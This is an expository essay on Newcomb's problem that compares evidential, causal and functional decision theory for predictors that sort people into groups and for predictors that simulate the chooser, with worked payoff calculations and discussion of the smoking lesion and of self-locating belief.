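# Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the chooser

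## The problem, the two standard answers and the question about simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when unsure of the outcome. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the choice, a predictor forecast what the chooser would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what it forecast this time.

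| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". One principle is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The other, dominance, is to take the option that is better however the world turns out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick presented the problem as a case in which the two principles conflict.

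People disagree about whether to take one box or both. Martin Gardner put the problem to readers of his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and Nozick went through their letters and reported the tally the next year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and most of the other 22 thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

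### The two standard answers

Nobody disputes the payoffs. The quarrel is over which probabilities to attach to the two columns.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act on whose performance the expected value is highest. A follower of EDT asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had one-boxed, and compares it with the news that she had two-boxed. For this she needs the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, here the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, does the sum for R = 0.9:

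One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 dollars

Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 dollars

So EDT favours one-boxing, and by a wide margin. The predictor need not be anywhere near that good, however. One-boxing has the higher value whenever

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin flip is therefore enough to favor taking one box, because the prize that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the guaranteed one. (If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55.) Nozick nevertheless presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he misjudged people, and several later writers have been satisfied with a predictor that is right nine times in ten.

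R is a frequency that an outside observer could tally, but the chooser has to reason from her own beliefs, including many about herself. Neal therefore requires that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser knows gives her reason to move her estimate of the predictor's accuracy away from R, whichever act she supposes she performs. A chooser fails this condition if she thinks she is quite unlike the people on whom the predictor built its record, or if she has found out what is in the box.

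Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. A follower of CDT sets aside what an act would merely reveal about things she cannot affect, such as whether the opaque box is already full or empty. If p is her probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars, so she gains 1,000 dollars by two-boxing at every value of p. This is the dominance argument, which the table also shows, since the lower entry in each column is larger by 1,000. Nozick made the argument more vivid by imagining a friend on the far side of the boxes, who can see into the open back of the opaque one but may not speak. Whatever the friend sees, the friend hopes that the chooser will take both boxes.

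Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. Many of Gardner's readers thought that two-boxers make the same mistake, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

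Nozick replied with another example, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. In Gardner's column, Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice does not affect who his father is. On Nozick's view, a correlation between act and state is therefore not enough to set dominance aside; the act has to influence the state. He also warned that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case unclear may also change the right answer.

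One-boxers also have a simpler argument, which is that they end up richer than two-boxers. Defenders of CDT usually answer that Newcomb's problem is an odd situation that rewards irrationality. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that writers on both sides say one theory performs better without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. In Sjölander's formal definitions, EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the mean utility among agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the mean utility that would result if an outside intervention made every agent do a and left everything the act does not affect unchanged. One-boxers are richer on average, but that does not settle whether a given two-boxer would have been richer had she left the 1,000 dollars behind.

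### What the usual statement leaves open

Neither calculation depends on how the predictor works. EDT uses its accuracy, and CDT assumes only that the prediction has already been made and that causes do not run backwards. In the 1974 column, Nozick let readers imagine the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures brain states, or as God.

But methods of prediction differ greatly. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes a program of his that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, using only crude patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. If so simple a method did as well with boxes, EDT would already favour one-boxing, even though the program did nothing like human deliberation. At the other extreme, a predictor gives the chooser's own decision procedure a description of the problem,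 runs it, and reads off the answer. Running the procedure or a close copy of it in this way is simulation. Neal argues that only simulation could predict a human being nearly perfectly. Nobody can test that claim at present. If it is right, the near-certainty that makes one-boxing so attractive to many people requires simulation.

CDT recommends taking both boxes in the standard problem only because the chooser is sure that nothing she does now can affect the opaque box. In the philosopher David Lewis's version of CDT, she lists the ways the things she cares about might depend causally on her act, then evaluates each act by averaging over the list. In the standard problem the list has two entries: the box is full whatever she does, and the box is empty whatever she does. If the predictor simulates her, there may be a third entry, on which the box comes to be full if and only if she now leaves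 the 1,000 dollars.

Two arguments for one-boxing are based on simulation, and they are easily confused. In the first, if a simulated chooser would think and see exactly what the real one does, the chooser cannot rule out that she is the simulated one, whose answer causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal made this point in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The second argument applies even if the chooser is certain that she is real. On this view, her deliberation settles the output of a procedure, and since the predictor ran or modelled the same procedure, the output is the same in both places. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show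 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anything runs or accurately models it.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes the two arguments by what the agent influences. In the argument from being simulated, the agent influences either its physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas in the argument from a shared computation it influences both at once. One argument can therefore apply without the other. If the chooser has proof that she is the real one, she no longer has to worry about being a simulation, but the shared computation remains. If the predictor works out the procedure's output from notes on scratch paper, it is much less plausible that the chooser might be the calculation on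 the paper, although Cooper and colleagues do consider whether she should identify with the prediction even so. The arguments also rest on different assumptions. Neal's version requires a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a simulation that works as the chooser's mind does is conscious as she is. Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend a kind of dependence that is neither ordinary causation nor mere correlation, and that holds for predictors but not for genes.

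### Which agent one is, and which rule one follows

A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable agents one is or, more loosely, about where one is in a known world. A walker with a perfect map may still not know which of two similar-looking junctions she is at. If a left turn leads to the village from one and into a bog from the other, she has to decide how likely she is to be at each before she can decide which way to go. Similarly, a chooser who believes that the predictor simulates her may know that there are two deliberations, one inside the predictor and one in front of the boxes, without knowing which is hers.

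The other distinction is between choosing an act and choosing a policy, which is a rule fixed in advance that specifies what to do, or the probability of each act, for each possible observation. For example, once a student has missed a deadline, accepting the late essay is little trouble for the teacher and helps the student, so accepting looks like the better act each time. But students who expect her to accept late essays hand them in late, so she may do better with a policy of refusing. The policy works by changing what students expect of her, and those expectations have already had their effect by the time an essay arrives late.

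Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected payoff judged before any prediction or observation, is to one-box. For a predictor that is right three times in four, Cooper and colleagues put the expected payoff of a one-boxing policy at 750,000 dollars and that of a two-boxing policy at 251,000. A defender of CDT can accept those figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a follower of CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs would choose, at the boxes, what the best policy prescribes. If so, the act and the policy would agree without giving up the causal rule.

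They add the caveat that if the predictor reads the chooser's DNA at birth, no commitment she makes afterwards can influence the forecast, so a follower of CDT who picks a policy at any later age will still pick two-boxing. The timing of the agent's decision can therefore matter as much as the method of prediction. A number of Gardner's readers saw this too. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, and would take both if it had made the forecast before then.

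In another version, both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can infer the prediction from their contents and, if she wants, do the opposite. Aaronson remarks that a prediction about a person is an unusual kind of knowledge because it may become false when the person learns it. He also points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him; a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Newcomb's payoff table doesn't guarantee that the predictor has more computing power than the chooser. If the chooser has more, she may be able to work out the prediction before she touches either box.

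## A predictor that sorts people into groups and simulates no one

A predictor can beat chance without simulating anyone, as long as some kinds of people take one box more often than others. It sorts choosers into groups by observable traits, such as schooling, birthplace or brain volume, and predicts from how people in each group have chosen before. Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could build such a predictor today. He argues that the chooser should take both boxes when facing it, although he favours taking one box when the predictor simulates the chooser.

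In one of his stories, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town, and a predictor there is right 80 per cent of the time (R = 0.8). The two groups differ in religion, diet and reading, and some of these differences correlate with how people approach Newcomb's problem. Suppose, for example, that 500 people from each group take part, and that 80 per cent of the Norwegians and 20 per cent of the Italians take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Norwegian and for no Italian.

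| Group | Choice | People | Each leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians (box full) | One box | 400 | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Norwegians (box full) | Both boxes | 100 | 1,001,000 dollars |
| Italians (box empty) | One box | 100 | 0 dollars |
| Italians (box empty) | Both boxes | 400 | 1,000 dollars |

The prediction is correct for 400 of the 500 one-boxers and for 400 of the 500 two-boxers. One-boxers leave with 800,000 dollars on average and two-boxers with 201,000, which are exactly the values that EDT attaches to the two acts when R is 0.8. But within each group, it is the two-boxers who leave with 1,000 dollars more. One-boxers are richer overall only because most of them are Norwegian. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

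Real populations would be less tidy. In one of Neal's examples, four-fifths of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor goes with the majority in each category, it correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it has to randomise. It can reach 77 per cent for each by filling the box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14 per cent or so of the larger one.

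Neal's predictor has to deceive people to get its data, because they may not do with real money what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. It tells a sample of people, falsely, that it has a certain accuracy, and watches what they choose. If it could not predict their choices that accurately, it tells a new sample a lower figure, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Nobody has done this, though the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closest in 1992, when they told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. There was no program, and the stakes were around a dollar. Sixty-five per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, though Neal thinks this figure is probably too high because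 they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

### What the chooser may know

Written as a formula, Neal's condition on the chooser's beliefs is

Pr(correct | she takes one box, B) = Pr(correct | she takes both, B) = R,

where B is everything she knows, including private facts about her past and how her deliberation is going. In the town, an Italian who knows the predictor's rule fails this condition. She knows that her box is empty, so the prediction is certainly right if she takes both boxes and certainly wrong if she takes one.

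*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) tells a story in which the same thing goes wrong. Two contestants on a game show face an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. The first, a single working parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra has asked her only whether she is one. Her classmates scoff at the first contestant for leaving 1,000 dollars behind. She then takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

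Neal points out that the student could have worked this out before she chose. She knows the one fact that Cassandra used, and her classmates have just shown her what philosophy students think. If she is 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty, she should stay that sure whether she supposes she takes one box or both. Her probability that Cassandra is right is then 0.99 if she takes both boxes but only 0.01 if she takes one. Her choice gives her no evidence about what the opaque box contains, so under both EDT and CDT she should take the extra 1,000 dollars.

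Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just enrolled and has not heard her classmates' opinions. She might then treat her own choice as evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her unusual past makes her unrepresentative of philosophy students, the condition fails again, since Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of them and still predict former intelligence officers badly.

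So the chooser has to be ignorant of the right things. Suppose an Italian in the town knows that the predictor goes by descent and that one group mostly takes one box while the other mostly takes both, but has no idea which is which. Before choosing, she thinks it equally likely that her own group is the one-boxing one. If she then takes one box, her probability that it is, and that her box is full, becomes

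(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same calculation, taking both boxes makes her 80 per cent sure that the box is empty. The condition therefore holds, and EDT favours taking only one box. The condition also holds if she knows every rate but not her own category, which is plausible when the categories depend on something like gene variants.

It is more fragile when she knows that the groups differ in size. Neal considers a predictor with R = 0.7 and a chooser who has no prior idea of the rates and whose category contains a fifth of the population. He calculates that she should put the predictor's accuracy in her own case at only 0.63. Private knowledge is a bigger threat, because a chooser who finds what she thinks is a new argument for two-boxing may doubt that any category could have revealed it. Neal concedes that whether anyone could satisfy the condition in practice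 is an empirical question. He needs to show only that we can imagine it without demons or future technology, and his examples do show this.

### One prediction for everybody

Neal removes the individual predictions to make the causal structure clearer. In his impersonal version, the predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box. If the share is above half, it fills the box for every participant; otherwise, it fills the box for no one. It tells the participants that the share is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

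If the group is the adults of Toronto and R = 0.8, a participant who thinks the two possibilities equally likely and sees herself as a typical Torontonian does the same calculation as the Italian above. If she takes one box, she should be 80 per cent sure that most of the city does too and that her box is full. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

But here two-boxers end up 1,000 dollars richer than one-boxers in the same city, so asking why two-boxers aren't rich is no longer an objection to two-boxing. If four-fifths of Toronto takes one box, everyone's opaque box is full, so two-boxers get 1,001,000 dollars and one-boxers get 1,000,000. If only one-fifth does, everyone's opaque box is empty, so two-boxers get 1,000 dollars and one-boxers get nothing. Neal concludes that it is rational to take both boxes, even though two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers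 expect to be rich.

A defender of EDT can reply that the participant does not know which kind of city she lives in, and that if we pool many cities, half of each kind, one-boxers are again richer on average by 599,000 dollars. However, this average has the same source as the one in the Norwegian and Italian town. One-boxers do better across cities because more of them live in cities where every box is full, and no participant can move to such a city by giving up 1,000 dollars. If that makes the average a bad reason to one-box in Toronto, it is hard to see why it would be a good one in the town, where groups take the place of cities.

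### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Neal's other comparison is with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT with the same structure as Nozick's story of the son and the fatal gene. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would enjoy smoking but cares far more about avoiding cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, yet EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

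Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence, which Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can feel whether she has this urge (the "tickle"), and once she knows, smoking tells her nothing more about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. Eells generalised this argument, as *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains. He held that a common cause can affect an agent's acts only through her beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows these already has all the evidence about that cause that her act could give. On his view, a follower of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.

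The defence requires Susan to know her own desires, but *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, disputes that she must know them. In decision theory, she need only choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, and she can do that without being able to report them. The post offers a variant in which a gene gives its carriers a desire to smoke so strong that they would accept cancer for it. You lack the gene but don't know this. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would prove that you are not one, so EDT recommends abstaining. The post expresses some doubt that the case is coherent. Huttegger defends a modest version of the tickle defence, in which the right kind of deliberation breaks the correlation between act and state.

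Neal avoids the defence by supposing that the lesion affects how people decide. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason as CDT prescribes, and people without it as EDT prescribes. Susan now has no urge that would reveal whether she has the lesion, so her decision is her first evidence. Ahmed thinks such a lesion is absurd. Any realistic lesion, he argues, would also increase smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, but this one would not, because CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do. Neal replies that we can suppose everybody has heard of it. Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion could not affect which one they use. Neal answers that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how easily careful people get decision theory wrong.

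This version is closer to Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs fix what everyone wants and people differ mainly in how they reason. Neal would still smoke. If he developed cancer and a non-smoker taunted him, he could answer, "Because I have the lesion, through no fault of my own". But the near-universal agreement about smoking concerns the original case, in which the tickle defence lets EDT give the same answer. Someone who smokes in the original case because of that defence need not smoke in this one. Neal grants that he is appealing to intuition, and Nozick's warning about using a clear case to settle an unclear one applies to him too.

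Viger and colleagues use a common cause to argue for the opposite conclusion. They say a rational person's psychology shapes both her choice and what the predictor sees in her, so the choice is part of a process that began before the prediction. They compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing, which comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly. A defender of CDT can take this as a reason only to become a committed one-boxer before the prediction, since they accept that the final choice does not cause the million to be there.

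### Paying for a gene test

The philosopher John Pollock argued in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) that asking how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In his main example, as Neal recounts it, you learn that the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers, and you can take a test to find out which you have. After the test you would know what was in the opaque box, and Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that you should then take both boxes, whichever variant you had. He therefore argues that you should take both without the test, and that it would be silly to pay 500 dollars for it.

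Ahmed, who defends EDT and one-boxing in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that the choice before the test and the choice after it are different problems. Your act is evidence about what is in the box only before the test, because afterwards you already know. It isn't odd, then, that different acts can be rational in the two problems. To find it odd, we would have to assume from the start that such evidence doesn't matter when the act has no effect on the box, and EDT denies that.

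This works as a defence of consistency. Pollock moves from "best whatever the test shows" to "best without the test" by dominance reasoning, which a follower of EDT accepts only when her act is no evidence about the state. So Pollock cannot use the gene test to refute her without relying on reasoning she rejects in this case.

It does make her position look expensive, though. Suppose R is 0.8, the variants are equally common, and deciding whether to take the test is no evidence about which she has. Without the test, she one-boxes and expects 800,000 dollars. If she takes the test, she knows she will take both boxes whatever it shows, so she expects only 501,000 dollars, less any fee. She should therefore refuse the test even if it is free, and pay a large sum to avoid hearing the result. A follower of CDT also declines to pay 500 dollars for the test, but because the result would not change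 what she does. Neal suggests that in his version of the lesion case a follower of EDT would pay to be tested and then smoke regardless, but that seems to require that paying is itself good news about the lesion.

Ahmed can accept all this without contradicting himself. But it is strange for a theory of rational choice to require people to refuse free information about a box that is already full or empty, so that their own choice can remain a sign that the box is full. When the predictor only sorts people into groups, the case for two-boxing is stronger, because any particular Norwegian or Italian would have found the same sum in the opaque box whichever way she chose.

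## A predictor that runs one simulation of the chooser

Suppose the predictor scans the chooser before she sees the boxes and runs one simulation of her deliberating in a copy of the room. It fills the opaque box only if the simulated chooser takes that box alone. Unlike a predictor that sorts people into groups, this one has to reproduce the chooser's reasoning, which the real chooser later repeats. Even a follower of CDT may then have reason to leave the 1,000 dollars, since she might be the simulated chooser, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

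### Where the argument came from

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, came close to this argument. The paper argues that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. On Lewis's account, the chooser gets the million if and only if some process that could predict her choice indicates that she will leave the thousand. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and his main example was simulation. To predict whether he would take his thousand, someone could put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, copied atom for atom.

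Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others brought up simulation without noticing that the chooser might then be the simulation. Leslie (1991) also complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points, but he argued instead that if a person has an exact double elsewhere in the universe, then by throwing a stone she makes certain that the double throws one. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. His argument applies even if she knows which of the two she is, so it is closer to the argument from a shared computation than to the argument that the chooser might be the simulation.

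In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A predictor that can forecast you as well as you can yourself therefore contains another copy of you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He imagines a chooser who happens to remember a summer camp counsellor scolding him for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Nobody could predict that choice without getting the memory right. Aaronson calls predicting how many boxes you will take "you-complete", because anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. The term is modelled on the NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for any one problem would give fast methods for a whole class of others.

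Neal had the idea long before that. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* mentions a paper he had written on it about twenty years earlier, which *Mind* rejected. The 2006 version also replies to Nozick's friend, who can see into the opaque box and hopes the chooser will take both. Neal says that the friend may not exist, if the predictor simulates the chooser but not the friend, and that if he does exist and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box. The second claim is doubtful, because a friend who knows that he is looking at the real boxes should still hope that the chooser takes both. Neal's claim requires a friend who is as unsure as the chooser about whether the scene is real, and that friend is not the better-informed adviser Nozick imagined.

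### The calculation

In 2026 Neal worked the argument out in detail. The chooser is either real or simulated, and her counterpart takes either one box or both, so there are four possible states. The table shows what the real person receives in each. Neal assumes that the chooser cares about what the real person receives, even if she is the simulation.

| | She is real; the simulation took one box | She is real; the simulation took both | She is simulated; the real person takes one box | She is simulated; the real person takes both |
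|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,001,000 dollars |
| She takes both | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars | 0 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Gain from one-boxing | −1,000 dollars | −1,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by 1,000 dollars if she is real and worse by 1,000,000 if she is simulated. There is one real chooser and one simulated one, and nothing she knows favours either, so Neal puts her credence in being real at 1/2. The gain from one-boxing under CDT is then

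0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

Cooper and colleagues give the same figure. It does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, R. R measures how likely the chooser's counterpart is to choose as she does, so changing R shifts probability between the two columns in which she is real, and between the two in which she is simulated. The gain is the same in both columns of each pair, so these shifts do not change the figure.

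EDT does use R. If she takes one box, the four states have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2, reading from left to right. If she takes both, the probabilities are (1 − R)/2, R/2, (1 − R)/2 and R/2. The expected values are

One-boxing: 1,000,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

Two-boxing: 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

and the difference is 999,000 × R. With R = 0.99, one-boxing is worth 995,005 dollars and two-boxing 5,995.

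When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is nearly twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT counts only the effects of this chooser's own choice, while EDT also counts the evidence that her counterpart has probably one-boxed too. If both one-box, the real person gets 2 × 499,500 = 999,000 dollars more than if both two-box. At R = 0.5, her choice gives no evidence about her counterpart's, and EDT's figure falls to 499,500, the same as CDT's.

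Neal says that CDT recommends one box at any value of R. This holds if the predictor's errors come from the simulation choosing differently from the real person. But he also mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after a perfect simulation, and there R does matter, because the simulated choice controls the million less reliably. If all the errors are the assistant's, the gain under CDT becomes 500,000 × (2R − 1) − 500 dollars. That is positive only when R is above 0.5005, which is the accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing in the ordinary problem. (This is arithmetic on Neal's payoffs.)

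The chooser does not gain by randomising her choice. Aaronson supposes that she takes one box with probability p and that the predictor fills the box with the same probability. She can then expect 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) dollars, which is highest when p is 1. Randomising can increase her expected winnings only if the predictor runs several simulations.

### How likely she must think it that she is simulated

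Even odds are far more than the argument needs. If s is her credence in being simulated, one-boxing is better under CDT whenever

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

which is to say s > 1/1001, or just under a tenth of one per cent. The threshold is simple arithmetic from the table. It is low because the prizes are so unequal. If the opaque box held only 10,000 dollars, it would be 1/11.

The threshold is so low that the chooser can decide without settling some hard questions about self-locating belief. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time by supposing that it flips a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the chooser once and bases the decision on the simulation's choice. There are two main views on how likely she should think it is that she is the simulation. Halfing keeps the chance of tails at 1/2 and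 splits it equally between the two choosers in the tails world, which gives 1/4. Thirding gives equal weight to each of the three places where she might be, which gives 1/3. Philosophers have argued over this choice for decades in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin determines whether someone wakes once or twice. Both answers are hundreds of times larger than the threshold of 1/1001.

The choice between thirding and halfing matters when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the opaque box may hold 2,500 dollars rather than a million. Against this predictor, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of 1,875 dollars, and two-boxing 1,625. A thirder who follows CDT expects to gain about 167 dollars by one-boxing, so she follows the best policy. A halfer who follows CDT expects to lose 125 dollars by one-boxing, so she takes both boxes. The thirder's choice fits a general result that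 Cooper and colleagues take from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. When an agent's choices affect the outcome only through exact copies of it, CDT combined with thirding always permits the ex ante optimal policy.

Neal sets aside a chooser who merely suspects that the predictor simulates people, but the threshold is so low that the case for taking one box can apply to her too. If she thinks there is a 1 in 400 chance that it simulates her, and splits that chance evenly between being real and being simulated, her credence in being simulated is 1/800, which is enough to favour taking one box. So Neal's advice to take both boxes from a predictor that sorts people into groups holds only if she is about 99.8 per cent sure that sorting is all it does. She can be that sure in his town of Norwegians and Italians, where nobody has the technology to simulate her, but she could hardly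 be that sure about a predictor that had never made a mistake.

### Whether the simulation has a point of view

The chooser can have some credence in being the simulation only if she thinks that it would have experiences, or at least that it reasons in a way she could mistake for her own. Neal assumes functionalism. Someone who rejects it may think that a simulation could duplicate everything a person does and still have no experiences, which would make it what philosophers call a zombie. Since the chooser knows that she has experiences, she would know that she is not such a simulation. Neal would then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into groups, and take both boxes, although he does not argue for this.

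That response is awkward because an accurate zombie simulation goes through the same steps, including announcing that it is obviously conscious and therefore real, and takes both boxes. The real chooser then finds the opaque box empty. She can say that she reasoned correctly and that the zombie's mistake was not her doing. Two-boxers give the same defense in the original problem, and it is no better or worse here.

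Cooper and colleagues also consider a version of the argument that does not rely on consciousness. Perhaps an agent should decide whether to identify with something else only by how that thing behaves or functions. In that case, an agent who believes that the prediction will match its own act should perhaps treat the prediction as a copy of itself, even if the predictor never ran a simulation. This makes the argument much more general. But when the prediction is only a calculation on paper, it is hard to say what the agent would be uncertain about, and "credence" may only be a name for the weight that makes CDT give the desired answer.

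Lewis's flesh-and-blood replica avoids the issue. Hardly anyone doubts that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person would think and feel, so with that kind of replica the argument needs no theory about minds in computers. Neal thinks artificial agents may call for a different answer from the human case. He is not sure whether two computers running the same program with identical inputs would produce two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, it is hard to say what a credence of 1/2 is about.

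### Whether the simulation cares about the real person's money

The simulated chooser will never get to spend any money, and the predictor will probably end the simulation soon after she decides. If she cares only about what happens to herself, her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, so she should decide as if she were real. CDT then again recommends taking both boxes.

In 2006 Neal gave two reasons why the simulated chooser might act to benefit the real one: she might sympathise with her, or she might have planned all along to give the money to a good cause. The second works better, because a hospital gets the same donation whether she is the simulation or the real chooser, so she needs no special feeling for anybody. In 2026 Neal also doubts that a simulation without concern for its counterpart is coherent. Such a being would care about "me" as distinct from someone almost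 exactly like me. But every decision is about the future, and people change from minute to minute, so the same attitude would leave her with no reason to care about her own future self.

That argument is too hasty, because most people think their future selves matter to them due to a continuous bodily and mental history, and no such history connects the simulation to the real chooser. Someone can think this a poor reason for concern without finding it incoherent. The argument also fits somewhat awkwardly with Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem, under which participants care only about the money they obtain and have no wish to affect what any other participant receives. To apply these conditions to the simulation, he has to count the real person's winnings as the simulation's own.

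Aaronson stipulates that even if you live in a simulated world, you are trying to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real one. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who arrived at the argument independently, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that the theory may fail at that point. It adds that anyone designing an agent to maximise utility would want to build in this kind of concern for the real "you". That is plausible for designed agents, but it does not establish what a human chooser should want.

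However, even slight concern for the real person can justify taking one box. Suppose that, if simulated, she values a dollar for the real person at a fraction c of a dollar for herself. At even odds, she should take one box whenever c × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so any c above a thousandth is enough. Neal's claim that total indifference would be bizarre therefore only has to support a very small degree of concern.

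Lewis's replica makes this premise harder to defend, though it helped with the question of consciousness. He wrote of the replica taking "his thousand", as if the replica had money of his own at stake. If a living duplicate can keep a real 1,000 dollars, and his choice affects only whether the original gets a million, a selfish chooser who does not know which of the two he is should still take the thousand, because he benefits from it either way.

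### Whether she could find out which she is

In Aaronson's story the chooser pinches himself to prove that he is real, and the simulated chooser does the same. A good simulation has to include the room as well as the brain, since a broken pencil could change the choice. It also has to include the chooser's beliefs about her situation. In the forum post, the predictor scans the real agent and runs a simulated one. It tells the simulated agent, as in the usual statement of the problem, that the prediction is already made, which is false at that point. The predictor then makes the real prediction from the simulated agent's choice. The real agent sees the boxes only after this, so the same statement is true when the real agent hears it.

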